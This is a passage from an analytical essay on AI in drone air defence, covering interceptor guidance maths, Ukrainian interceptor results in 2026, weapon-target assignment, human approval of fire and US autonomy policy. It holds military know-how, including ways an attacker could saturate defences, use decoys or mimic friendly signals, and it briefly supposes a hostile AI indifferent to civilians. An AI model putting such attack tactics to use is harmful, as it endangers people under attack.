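where *a* is the sideways acceleration, *V* the speed at which the two are closing, *ω* the rate at which the direction changes, in radians per second, and *N* a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the two close at 222 metres per second, the direction shifts by 1 degree per second and *N* is 3, the interceptor has to accelerate sideways at about 12 metres per second squared. This suits a cheap camera, which measures direction well and distance badly, though the guidance still needs a rough value for the closing speed.

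Automatic steering matters more when the target is fast. An interceptor flying at 310 km/h takes 29 seconds to close the last kilometre when chasing a propeller-driven Shahed flying at 185 km/h. An interceptor flying at 300 km/h head-on towards a 500 km/h drone closes the same distance in 4.5 seconds. If it is on course to miss by 50 metres, it needs a sideways acceleration of 4.9 metres per second squared to correct this in time. If a pilot takes 1.5 seconds to notice and react, the interceptor has 3 seconds left and needs 11.1 metres per second squared, more than twice as much.

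### What the pilot still does

*Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia* (Varenikova, New York Times, June 2026) describes a demonstration of SkyFall's P1-Sun Long interceptor against a replica Shahed. The company had trained its AI on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions. The AI found the replica long before the pilot could and marked it with a green square on his screen. He flew closer until he could see its outline clearly, ordered the system to follow it and let go of the controls. When the interceptor was close enough, he pressed a button to make it attack.

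El Español's *Zirka, el dron ucraniano con inteligencia artificial que caza y destruye* (2026) describes the Zirka, a Ukrainian drone whose image recognition runs on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobbyist computer. Varenikova also reports on MaXon, a start-up whose system automates 95% of an interception, according to Ukraine's defence minister at the time. It is unclear what the 95% measures, since the system can't launch by itself and an operator still chooses the target.

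| System | What the AI does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Brave1 turret | Finds and tracks the drone, predicts its path, aims | Presses the button to fire |
| P1-Sun Long | Spots the drone, follows it on command, steers the final attack | Launches, flies close, orders the lock and the attack |
| Zirka | Spots the drone and follows it | Confirms what it is, sets the closing speed |
| MaXon's system | Guides the interceptor to the drone, identifies it, attacks | Launches, chooses the target, authorises the attack |

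### How often interceptors hit

SkyFall counted dozens of AI-assisted strikes between November 2025 and June 2026, among thousands of interceptions in total. If that means 50 out of 5,000, AI helped with 1% of interceptions. This fits with a March report in Air Force Times, *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026), that pilots still rammed targets manually or set off a charge close to them.

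The published success rates therefore mostly measure pilots. RMF24's *Strąca drony uderzeniowe, ma dużą skuteczność. Ukraina prezentuje broń na Rosjan* reports that SkyFall claims 80–100% for the P1-Sun, depending on the pilot and the weather. The crew in UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian interceptor drones tear through Russian Shahed swarms with 95% kill rate* claims about 95% for the Sting, another interceptor. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), from Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, gives just over 60% for interceptor missions in general. The last figure is probably closest to the normal rate, because the others come from a manufacturer and a crew describing its own results. None of the figures separates AI-assisted flights from manual ones, so they don't show how much the AI adds.

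Some practitioners are much more sceptical. Marc Lange, who tests such systems and writes as techwars (2026), claims that interceptor drones shoot down few or no targets in most demonstrations. He blames cheap sensors and software that is hard to train and often fooled, and notes that Ukraine still employs thousands of interceptor pilots. He gives no figures, but the US military's recent trials lend his claim some support.

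In November 2026 the Pentagon tested equipment from about 20 companies in the Arizona desert. Vedomosti's *Часть противодроновых систем не сработала на испытаниях армии США в Аризоне* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that two interceptors only grazed their targets, another couldn't take off in the heat, and one made a direct hit without destroying its target. One of the two that grazed their targets, the Bumblebee, destroyed the target on its next attempt after a software adjustment. Its maker's other interceptors already fly in Ukraine. Another company's interceptor brought down its target in under two minutes. These results don't give a failure rate without the total number of attempts. The US Army also tested a pilot-steered interceptor in Poland that month and hasn't released the results, according to El Cronista's *Instead of firing pricey missiles at cheap drones*.

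AI steers well when it has a good sensor. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* reports that an AI flying an experimental jet intercepted a crewed aircraft 27 times in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor made for fighter aircraft. The account relies on Lockheed Martin, which built the AI, and the jet didn't have to hit anything. The sensor is also far too expensive for a drone that destroys itself, which supports Lange's view that part of the difficulty is doing the job with cheap parts.

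### Reaching a drone that is faster than the interceptor

An interceptor flying at 300 km/h can't catch a drone flying at 500 km/h from behind, because the drone pulls away by more than 3 kilometres every minute. But the interceptor can still get in front of the drone if it launches early enough.

Suppose the drone flies in a straight line, and the defenders detect it a distance *W* before the point where its path comes closest to the launch site. Let *k* be the interceptor's speed divided by the drone's. By the time the drone has flown a distance *x*, the interceptor has flown *kx*. For the two to meet there, a launch site at a distance *d* to the side of the path must satisfy

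(*x* − *W*)² + *d*² = (*kx*)².

The largest possible *d* comes at *x* = *W* / (1 − *k*²), which gives

*d* = *W* × *k* / √(1 − *k*²).

With *k* = 300 / 500 = 0.6 and 40 kilometres of warning, the interceptor can reach a path 40 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 30 kilometres to the side. They meet after 7.5 minutes, when the drone has flown 62.5 kilometres and the interceptor has flown 37.5 kilometres. The P1-Sun's range is slightly shorter than that, at 34 kilometres, but it can still reach a path 29.6 kilometres to the side by meeting the drone a little earlier.

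More seriously, the interceptor meets the drone 22.5 kilometres after the drone has passed its closest point. If the drone's target is at or before the meeting point, the interceptor is too late. If the interceptor has to catch the drone by the closest point, its reach is only *k* × *W*, or 24 kilometres.

| Interceptor speed | Drone speed | Greatest reach to the side | Flight needed for it | Reach before the drone passes |
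|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km/h | 500 km/h | 30 km | 37.5 km | 24 km |
| 370 km/h | 500 km/h | 44 km | 65 km | 30 km |
| 400 km/h | 500 km/h | 53 km | 89 km | 32 km |
| 320 km/h | 600 km/h | 25 km | 30 km | 21 km |

All rows assume 40 kilometres of warning, an instant launch and no time lost climbing. The 370 km/h row matches SkyFall's JetKiller, which has a range of 30 kilometres. The 400 km/h row matches the LITAVR+, which can operate up to 35 kilometres away, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *The Prytula Foundation showed the LITAVR+ system from F-Drones destroying a "Geran-4"*. For both, the greatest reach in the table exceeds the distance they can fly, so a faster interceptor also needs a bigger battery or a more efficient airframe.

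The interceptor's camera reduces its reach further. When an interceptor flies straight to meet a drone at its greatest reach, the drone stays 90 degrees to its side the whole way, outside the view of a forward-looking camera. If the camera covers 45 degrees to either side, the 300 km/h interceptor can keep the drone in view only if the drone's path is no more than about 19 kilometres away. A camera that swivels, or a late turn towards the drone, would recover some of the lost reach.

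The drone may also change course. Soldiers near Kyiv told The Kyiv Independent that Russian drones do this when interceptors approach. An interceptor at the edge of its reach has no time to spare, so the drone can escape by turning away slightly. A superhuman attacker could plan such turns for hundreds of drones at once. But a drone sent to hit a power station must eventually fly to it, so a slow interceptor can wait nearby. Defenders who wait there give up earlier chances to shoot the drone down, and the wreckage may fall on the station.

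### What faster decisions and better aim are worth

Each minute of delay lets a 500 km/h drone fly 8.3 kilometres, which shortens the 300 km/h interceptor's maximum reach by 6.25 kilometres. The crew quoted by UNITED24 Media needs about 30 seconds to launch, so even an AI that launched instantly would add only about 3 kilometres of reach. Varenikova reports that SkyFall is testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects an attack. If an interceptor can return, crews can also launch it first and decide later whether to use it. The U.S. Army's *Army Air Defenders assess IonStrike interceptors to support Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative* describes the IonStrike working this way.

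Deciding a minute sooner can save defenders as many launch sites as making their interceptors 100 km/h faster. Suppose they place sites in a ring 50 kilometres from a city centre, detect drones 40 kilometres outside the ring, and want to catch every 500 km/h drone before it crosses. With 300 km/h interceptors and a one-minute delay, they need nine sites. Removing the delay reduces that to seven, with each site covering 24 kilometres of the ring in each direction. Raising the interceptors' speed to 400 km/h as well reduces it to five.

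With better aim, defenders need fewer interceptors for each drone. If each interceptor has a 60% chance of success and they fail independently, the defenders have to send five at every drone to let only about 1% through. At 90%, they need two. Improving aim is probably the most valuable thing AI could do for interceptors, because the same stock would then stop two and a half times as many drones. But copies of the same software tend to fail in the same way, so an attacker that finds a manoeuvre or a paint pattern that breaks the camera lock could defeat every interceptor sent at a drone.

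An interceptor that is faster than its target can try again after a miss, and software can't give a slower interceptor that second attempt. A P1-Sun that misses a propeller-driven Shahed can turn around and catch up with it, but it is too slow to do the same with a jet-powered drone. Ukraine's results partly reflect this. In September 2026 it shot down 55% of jet-powered drones, compared with a usual rate of over 90% for propeller-driven ones, according to N1's *Ukrajinci razvili novi dron za borbu protiv najbržih ruskih letjelica*. These rates include drones shot down by missiles, guns and fighter aircraft, and the jet-powered drones also fly higher, so speed doesn't explain the whole difference.

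Some newer interceptors are approaching the speed of jet-powered drones. Anews' *German-Ukrainian firm says interceptor downed Russian Geran-5 drone in Ukraine* (2026) reports a manufacturer's claim that its 450 km/h SPYS interceptor shot down a jet-powered drone that can fly slightly faster. Much faster interceptors would probably need jet engines, and The Kyiv Independent considers it unlikely that Ukraine can build enough jet-powered interceptors, because the West has no supply chain for cheap jet engines.

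## Assigning weapons and approving fire at machine speed

Accurate aim does little good if three guns fire at the same drone while another flies past them. The defenders have to divide the targets among their weapons, and a person or a program has to decide whether to fire. Computers already assign targets well, but the decision to fire is harder to hand over to them, because shooting at the wrong aircraft may kill the defenders' own people.

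### Choosing which weapon fires at which drone

Each weapon has some chance of destroying each drone, and each drone would do some amount of damage if it got through. Solving the weapon-target assignment problem means finding the plan with the lowest expected damage,

*D* = Σᵢ *V*ᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ),

where *V*ᵢ is the damage drone *i* would do and *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon *j* destroys it. *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon *j* fires at drone *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and each weapon can fire at only one drone. The product Πⱼ gives the chance that a drone survives every shot at it, if the shots fail independently. The sum Σᵢ adds up the damage from all the drones.

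Suppose there are two equally dangerous drones and two weapons. Weapon A hits drone 1 with a chance of 0.9 and drone 2 with a chance of 0.8. Weapon B hits them with chances of 0.8 and 0.3. With both values set to 1, *D* is the number of drones that the defenders can expect to survive:

| Plan | Drone 1 survives | Drone 2 survives | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires at 1, B at 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
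| A fires at 2, B at 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Both fire at 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Both fire at 2 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.14 |

A hurried crew might take the best single shot first, which is A at drone 1. That leaves B with a poor shot at drone 2, and on average 0.8 drones survive. The best plan swaps the targets. A is slightly less accurate against drone 2, but B has a good shot at drone 1, and on average only 0.4 drones survive.

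With two weapons and two drones, there are only four ways to assign each weapon a target, and anyone can check them all. With 20 weapons and 100 drones, there are 100^20 = 10^40. A computer that checked a billion billion plans per second would need more than 20,000 times the age of the universe to check them all. A planner also can't choose each weapon's target separately, because a second shot at a drone adds less if the first is likely to hit. Mathematicians class the problem as NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that quickly finds the exact best plan in every large case.

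Defenders don't need the exact best plan, though. Ordinary optimisation programs can find nearly optimal plans for hundreds of weapons within seconds. Even the hurried crew's rule of repeatedly picking whichever remaining shot prevents the most damage always prevents at least half as much damage as the best plan would. In the example, it prevents 1.2 out of a possible 1.6. A far more intelligent AI working from the same numbers could therefore prevent at most twice as much damage as a program following this simple rule.

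The damage estimates are a bigger weakness. If drone 1 is expected to do ten times as much damage as drone 2, the best plan is to fire both weapons at drone 1. If drone 1 is actually an unarmed decoy, the defenders waste both shots and drone 2 gets through. A superhuman attacker could probably gain more by disguising which drones matter than by out-calculating the defenders' software.

Defenders can also save shots by waiting to see whether the first one hits. If an interceptor has a 60% chance of success, two interceptors launched together destroy the drone 84% of the time. Launching one and sending the second only after a miss gives the same 84% but uses 1.4 interceptors on average. A stock of 140 would then be enough for 100 drones instead of 70. This only works if there is time for a second flight, so quick decisions and early detection also save interceptors.

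### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), on how well AI helps its officers plan. The Air Force claimed that in DASH-1, held that summer, AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes DASH-2, which came closest to the weapon-target assignment problem. Six company teams and one Air Force team had two weeks to write software that picks the best available weapon for a target. The Air Force then compared crews working alone with crews using the software.

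Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. However, Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme behind the experiments, told reporters that some of the AI's plans wouldn't have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as the humans, who presumably made mistakes too.

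The software loses much of its speed advantage if somebody has to check its plans. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, although a single change to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%. If an officer takes a minute to check each plan and 70% are sound, finding a sound one takes 1.4 checks on average, or about a minute and a half, compared with more than five minutes for each human plan. That makes the software about three times as fast, but a minute may be too short to notice subtle errors.

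In DASH-3, officers from the United States, Canada and Britain and another set of AI tools worked on more complicated problems, such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting warship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans were workable 97% of the time. The officers typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were workable.

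That comparison put the humans at an unusual disadvantage. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, says the problems were designed to go beyond the officers' normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the humans often forgot or misremembered them under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the documents so that its software could read them. Ohlund also says that none of the tools was ready for real use and that they performed only one of the 13 steps needed for an executable plan.

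The 97% is also the best score among several tools, so part of it may be luck. If six tools all had a true success rate of 90% and judges scored 30 plans from each, there would be a 70% chance that at least one scored 97% or higher. The Air Force was reporting on its own project, and no enemy adapted to the plans. The experimenters had to add weather by hand, because the simulation couldn't include it properly.

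DASH is decent evidence that AI can quickly produce plans for military staff to choose from. It is weaker evidence about drone defence, where the choices are simpler but the crew has seconds instead of minutes. The attacker could use similar tools to plan its strikes without waiting for an officer to check them.

### One operator and four guns

Once a program can assign weapons almost instantly, human approval may become the slowest step. Suppose that 60 drones arrive evenly over 300 seconds at a site with four guns. Each gun needs 15 seconds per target, and one operator needs 10 seconds to approve each engagement. The number of drones that the defenders can engage is the smallest of three numbers:

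- the drones that arrive: 60
- the operator's approvals: 300 / 10 = 30
- the guns' engagements: 4 × 300 / 15 = 80

The operator therefore permits only 30 engagements, and the other 30 drones fly past guns that are idle more than half the time. With automatic approval, the guns can carry out all 80 engagements they are capable of, so the defenders can engage every drone once and have 20 engagements left for second attempts. If each engagement succeeds 80% of the time, 36 drones get through with the single operator, compared with two or three with automatic approval, provided the drones missed the first time stay in range long enough for a second attempt.

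A second operator would also solve the problem, because two people can approve 60 engagements in 300 seconds. Three could approve 90, more than the guns can carry out. Defenders can therefore keep human approval against an attack of this size if they have enough trained people and can divide the targets between them.

More operators or automation can't raise the number of engagements beyond what the guns can carry out. If 200 drones arrive in the same 300 seconds, automatic approval raises the number of engagements from 30 to 80, which still leaves 120 drones unengaged. The defenders would need ten guns to engage every drone once.

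The attacker can also tighten the limit without building more drones by having them arrive together. If the original 60 drones arrive within 60 seconds, one operator can approve six engagements and the four guns can carry out 16. Automating approval allows ten more engagements, but 44 drones still go unengaged. Human planners already try to coordinate arrivals this way, and a superhuman attacker could presumably time them much more precisely.

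### Human approval and supervised automatic fire

An operator doesn't have to approve every shot separately. The main US policy on this subject is a Pentagon directive, Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known by its number, 3000.09. It requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than requiring a person to approve each shot. It distinguishes weapons by what the operator decides:

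| Type of weapon | What the operator does | What the weapon can do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or a specific group of targets | Find and track targets, rank them, time the shot, steer to the target |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches and can stop an engagement | Select and engage targets |
| Other autonomous | Activates the weapon | Select and engage targets |

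Ukraine's one-button turrets would be semi-autonomous under these definitions. So would a battery whose operator approves a whole group at once, since the directive counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a specific group. A general type of target doesn't count, so an operator couldn't approve "all Shaheds" in advance. If an operator can approve the 60 drones in six groups of ten, at 10 seconds per group, the approvals take one minute. The guns then limit how fast the battery can shoot down the drones, as they do with full automation. The risk is that a friendly aircraft strays into one of the groups.

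Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The directive makes an exception for operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed site, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for individual decisions. The targets must be equipment, such as uncrewed drones, rather than people. Automatic jammers that don't physically destroy anything can also skip the senior review. Exempt weapons still have to pass testing and legal review.

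The Pentagon could therefore already defend a base with guns that choose their own targets, as long as a person can stop them. An unstaffed electrical substation doesn't clearly fit the exception, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

In a large attack, however, a supervisor can't check most of what the guns do. The four guns together start a new engagement every 3.75 seconds. If the supervisor still needs 10 seconds to judge each one, they can judge only 30 of the 80 engagements, and the other 50 go ahead unchecked. The supervisor can still stop all the guns if something looks badly wrong, but every drone can then fly at the target unopposed.

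### Changes to US policy in 2026

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it, and ordered yearly reviews after that. The memorandum doesn't specify what the new rules should permit. It calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that respect the chain of command and that people can monitor and correct. No updated text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to what the policy allows.

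A week after the memorandum, US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk. He was concerned that testing would be shortened and that commanders would lose the ability to exercise judgement. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a broader definition of a weapon system that includes the software linking sensors to weapons. Under that definition, the program that assigns targets to the four guns would need the same scrutiny as the guns.

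US military doctrine is moving towards more automation. In its guide to choosing targets, revised in April 2026, the Pentagon now foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That is hard to reconcile with automatic guns like the Phalanx, unless "AI" excludes older software.

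The Pentagon has also made it quicker to get counter-drone weapons to troops. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a memo of 28 September calls for legal reviews within ten days but doesn't change the rules on using the weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a later version, under which officials must record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". This makes officials answer for delay as well as recklessness, and probably makes them more willing to accept a weapon that sometimes shoots at the wrong thing.

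### Friendly fire

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, shot down two friendly jets. On 23 March, a Patriot system killed both crew members of a British Tornado after misidentifying it as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriots misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

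Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that war, so the Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. But they fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so two of their 11 targets were friendly. As with the classifier's false alarms, that share is high because nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the losses. It found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. The Patriot's operators could have prevented the launch that killed the Tornado's crew, but they had about a minute to decide and accepted the computer's label.

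People tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when they have reason to doubt it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. This can make human approval nearly worthless. Suppose a program wrongly marks two friendly aircraft as hostile during an attack. An operator who catches 90% of such errors reduces the expected number of wrong shots from 2 to 0.2. A tired operator who approves everything prevents neither shot and adds 10 seconds to each engagement. People are especially likely to stop checking a program that is usually right, so better software can make its remaining errors harder to catch.

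Defenders have to weigh these errors against the drones they would miss by waiting. If *q* is the chance that a target is hostile, *L* is the damage it would do if hostile and *C* is the cost of shooting down a friendly aircraft, it makes sense to fire when

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If shooting down a friendly aircraft with people on board is nine times as bad as the damage from one drone, the defenders should wait to fire until they are 90% sure the target is hostile. A hostile AI that doesn't care about the people below has a *C* close to zero and can fire at anything that might be an enemy. It might shoot down some of its own drones, but it can build more.

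That caution delays fire. If each new sensor reading is four times as likely to come from a hostile drone as from a friendly aircraft, a defender who starts out 50% sure that an object is hostile becomes 80% sure after one reading and 94% sure after two. At one reading every 4 seconds, two readings take 8 seconds, and a drone flying at 50 metres per second comes 400 metres closer in that time. The attacker can lengthen the wait by flying its drones near airliners or by imitating the signals that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. The defenders' own interceptors also make identification harder, since sending 60 interceptors against 60 drones makes half of the objects in the sky friendly.

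Defenders can reduce *C* before an attack by keeping crewed aircraft out of the area around each gun. If the worst likely mistake is shooting down one of their own interceptors, and that is a quarter as bad as letting a drone through, they can fire at anything with more than a 20% chance of being hostile. That makes automatic fire much easier to justify. The 2023 directive already requires weapons to finish their engagements within the area and time the commander intended, or to stop or ask for instructions. However, a country can't ground its airliners and rescue helicopters for months, and an attacker could force it to choose between flights and automatic fire by sending a few drones every night.

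## Designing and fielding countermeasures with AI

Good aim and quick approval don't help against a drone that the defenders' weapons can't reach. The defenders then have to design and field a better weapon. AI can do some of the steps in hours, but others depend on materials, weather and factories. Ukraine had to go through all these steps in 2026, when Russia switched to jet-powered attack drones.

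### The loop, step by step

| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes physical time |
|---|---|---|
| Capture or observe the threat | Searching video and sensor records, identifying parts | Waiting for a drone to come down intact, taking it apart |
| Model it | Estimating its speed, range and weak points | Measuring its engine and radar echo |
| Generate designs | Proposing thousands of shapes, circuits and steering programs | Almost nothing |
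| Simulate them | Predicting results without running every full simulation | Computer time |
| Build and test | Choosing the tests, analysing flight data | Parts, weather, test ranges, realistic targets |
| Produce | Planning the work, finding substitute parts | Engines, batteries, machines, workers |
| Train crews | Realistic simulators, automatic steering that needs less skill | Practice flights |
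| Deploy | Choosing sites, sending out software updates | Transport, launchers, radars |

Designers can often work out what they need from simple physics before using any AI. Air resistance grows with the square of speed, and the power needed to overcome it grows with the cube. Flying an interceptor of the same size and shape at 500 km/h instead of 300 km/h therefore takes (5/3)³ = 4.6 times the power and 2.8 times the energy per kilometre. A better wing or body can reduce these numbers, but even a clever designer still needs a stronger motor and a bigger battery, or a jet engine.

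A faster drone also needs more room to turn. If it can accelerate sideways at 30 metres per second squared, its turning circle has a radius of about 230 metres at 300 km/h and 640 metres at 500 km/h. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, says in Glavred's *Перехоплювачі реактивних "Шахедів" були "готові" ще взимку* (2026) that making a drone fly fast in a straight line is the easiest part of the job, and that the hard part is making it agile enough to follow a target that dodges.

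### Design tools that don't need a general AI

In a *narrow design loop*, engineers use optimisers, simulators and learned models rather than a general AI. An optimiser proposes a design, a simulator predicts how well it would fly, and the optimiser uses that prediction to propose a better one.

The simulator is usually the slow part. Suppose engineers with 20 computers want to compare 10,000 wing shapes, and each detailed airflow simulation takes two hours. Simulating every shape takes 1,000 hours, or almost 42 days. Instead, they can simulate 500 shapes in 50 hours and train a neural network on the results. The network then ranks all 10,000 shapes within minutes, and the engineers simulate the top 100 in another 10 hours. This takes about 60 hours in total, which is 17 times faster. The network's predictions may be wrong for shapes unlike those it trained on, so the best design could miss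 the top 100. The final simulations should reveal any bad design that the network ranked too high.

Defenders who don't trust a general AI could still use tools like these, although someone could tamper with them.

The press reports on Ukraine's new interceptors don't measure how much faster their designers worked with AI, so the speed-ups in the next calculation are assumptions. There is better evidence that defenders can change software quickly, such as the Bumblebee's adjustment between attempts and the two-week DASH-2 projects.

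New software can sometimes make up for slower hardware. In July 2026, the Ukrainian company WIY Drones presented its SPYS interceptor and claimed that it could hit targets flying at up to 600 km/h, partly because of a program for attacking them head-on (UNN, *What to use to shoot down jet-powered drones*). Yuriy Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, told Reuters that head-on interceptions had already succeeded, both with guidance software and with manual piloting, but that the technology wasn't ready for large-scale use (The Straits Times, *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*).

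### How much time faster thinking saves

Suppose the defenders need 90 days to answer a new drone, of which 40 days are thinking and 50 are physical work. If AI does the thinking *s* times faster than people, the whole cycle takes

*T* = 50 + 40 / *s* days.

An AI ten times faster than people would cut the cycle to 54 days, and one a hundred times faster would cut it to 50.4. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't get below 50 days, so the defenders would never be more than 1.8 times as fast as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who applied it to computers that split a job among many processors.

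Saving a modest amount of time can still matter a lot if the attacker keeps changing its drones. Suppose it introduces a new design every 60 days. Defenders who need 90 days to field a countermeasure never have one before the next design arrives, while defenders who need 54 days have one for the last 6 of every 60 days. Making the AI another ten times faster would add fewer than 4 days to those 6.

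The main objection to this calculation is that it treats the 50 physical days as fixed. A superhuman designer might get a drone right after one test where people need several. Suppose the 50 days consist of three rounds of building and testing, at 10 days each, and 20 days of production, training and delivery. An AI that needs only one round saves 20 days, which is far more than it gains by thinking a hundred times faster instead of ten. Automated factories could shorten the production part as well:

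| Defenders' AI | Thinking | Physical work | Whole cycle | Days with an answer, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 days | 50 days | 90 days | 0 |
| 10 times faster | 4 days | 50 days | 54 days | 6 |
| 100 times faster | 0.4 days | 50 days | 50.4 days | 9.6 |
| 100 times faster, one round of tests | 0.4 days | 30 days | 30.4 days | 29.6 |
| The same, with production and delivery twice as fast | 0.4 days | 20 days | 20.4 days | 39.6 |

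I think this objection is right in principle but has limits. Besides revealing the designer's mistakes, tests show how the enemy's drone behaves, which an AI can't work out from physics alone. The defenders may also want proof that the weapon works. To be 95% confident that an interceptor succeeds at least 90% of the time, they need 29 flights without a failure, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. They could skip those flights only if they were willing to trust the AI's claim that the interceptor works.

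An attacker with a superhuman designer and automated factories would also shorten its own cycle. If it introduced a new design every 20 days, even the defenders in the last row would always be slightly too late.

### How jet-powered drones outran Ukraine's interceptors

At the start of 2026, Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones seemed to be winning. Commander-in-chief Oleksandr Syrskyi announced on 3 March that interceptors had brought down over 70% of the Shaheds downed in and around Kyiv in February. Radio Svoboda's *Сирський: у лютому дрони-перехоплювачі збили понад 70% «Шахедів»* (2026) also reports that interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties that month and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, or roughly one for every four sorties.

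The 70% is a share of the drones that Ukraine shot down, so it doesn't show how many got through. *Winter has grounded Ukraine's interceptor drones, gutting Kyiv's air defense* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) describes pilots keeping their drones warm until launch because temperatures as low as −20°C weakened the batteries. Fog, snow and low cloud also made interception harder. Results improved in spring. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor sorties rose by almost 55% in March and that Russian drone activity fell noticeably after May.

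Russia then sent faster drones. Harasym and colleagues count around 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. *Ukraine races to field faster interceptors as Russia hammers its energy grid* (Livingstone, 2026) describes the July increase as fivefold. Military data seen by Reuters show about 450 drones in June and 2,850 in August, but these figures include every drone with a speed between 240 and 500 km/h. The counts differ, but in all the sources the number of faster drones grew several times over within weeks.

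In early July, Ukraine's military invited a large group of companies to test new interceptors. Two sources told Reuters that many of the drones were hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 km/h, and that some crashed into fields and forests. On 15 September, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that a new interceptor had hit a jet-powered drone but that its control system needed more work, according to Taradiuk (2026), in *Ukraine has 'successfully tested' new interceptor against Russian jet-powered drones*. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that a week later the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets scored the first kills of jet-powered drones with its Sting S. Katola adds that the faster attack drones can leave mobile gun crews only six seconds to react, down from about a minute.

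By mid-October the jet-powered drones could reach 600 km/h, faster than most Ukrainian interceptors could fly. Livingstone writes that Ukraine had to rely on F-16 fighters, AI-aimed turrets and scarce missiles. In one night, Russia launched 167 drones and missiles, including 77 jet-powered drones. Ukrainian officials said the jet-powered drones hit one of Kyiv's main power plants and left 600,000 without power.

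| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones launched | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| June | 350–450 | |
| July | about 1,500 | |
| August | about 2,850 | |
| 1–26 September | 2,730 | 55% |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 in one week | 77% |

### The defenders' results by December

The November figures come from Ukraine's General Staff. ua.news' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports that Ukrainian forces stopped 871 of the 1,126 jet-powered drones that week (77%), compared with 91% of the other drones. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, calculates that they did not stop 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones. Jets were about 60% of the drones Russia launched and almost 80% of those Ukraine failed to stop.

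Going from 55% to 77% is a real improvement if the figures are accurate, but single days can mislead. On 30 September, when the usual rate was still below 60%, Ukraine stopped 84% of the jet Shahed drones in one raid, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). A week with over a thousand drones is better evidence than one raid, though the General Staff has an interest in reporting high interception rates.

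The cause of the improvement is unclear. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) credits a better organised defence with interceptor drones, but notes that Ukraine hasn't disclosed its methods. The new high-speed models probably explain only a small part of the improvement. On 2 October, Zelensky expected one model to reach about 400 units by the end of the month while four others remained in testing, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine aims to produce up to 400 interceptor drones*. Kostiantyn Kryvolap, an aviation expert cited by Glavred, estimates that Ukraine would need 10,000 interceptors against 3,000 jets a month, or 3.3 for each jet. At that ratio, 400 interceptors would bring down 120 jets in total, whereas Ukraine stopped about 250 more jets in that one November week than it would have at September's rate.

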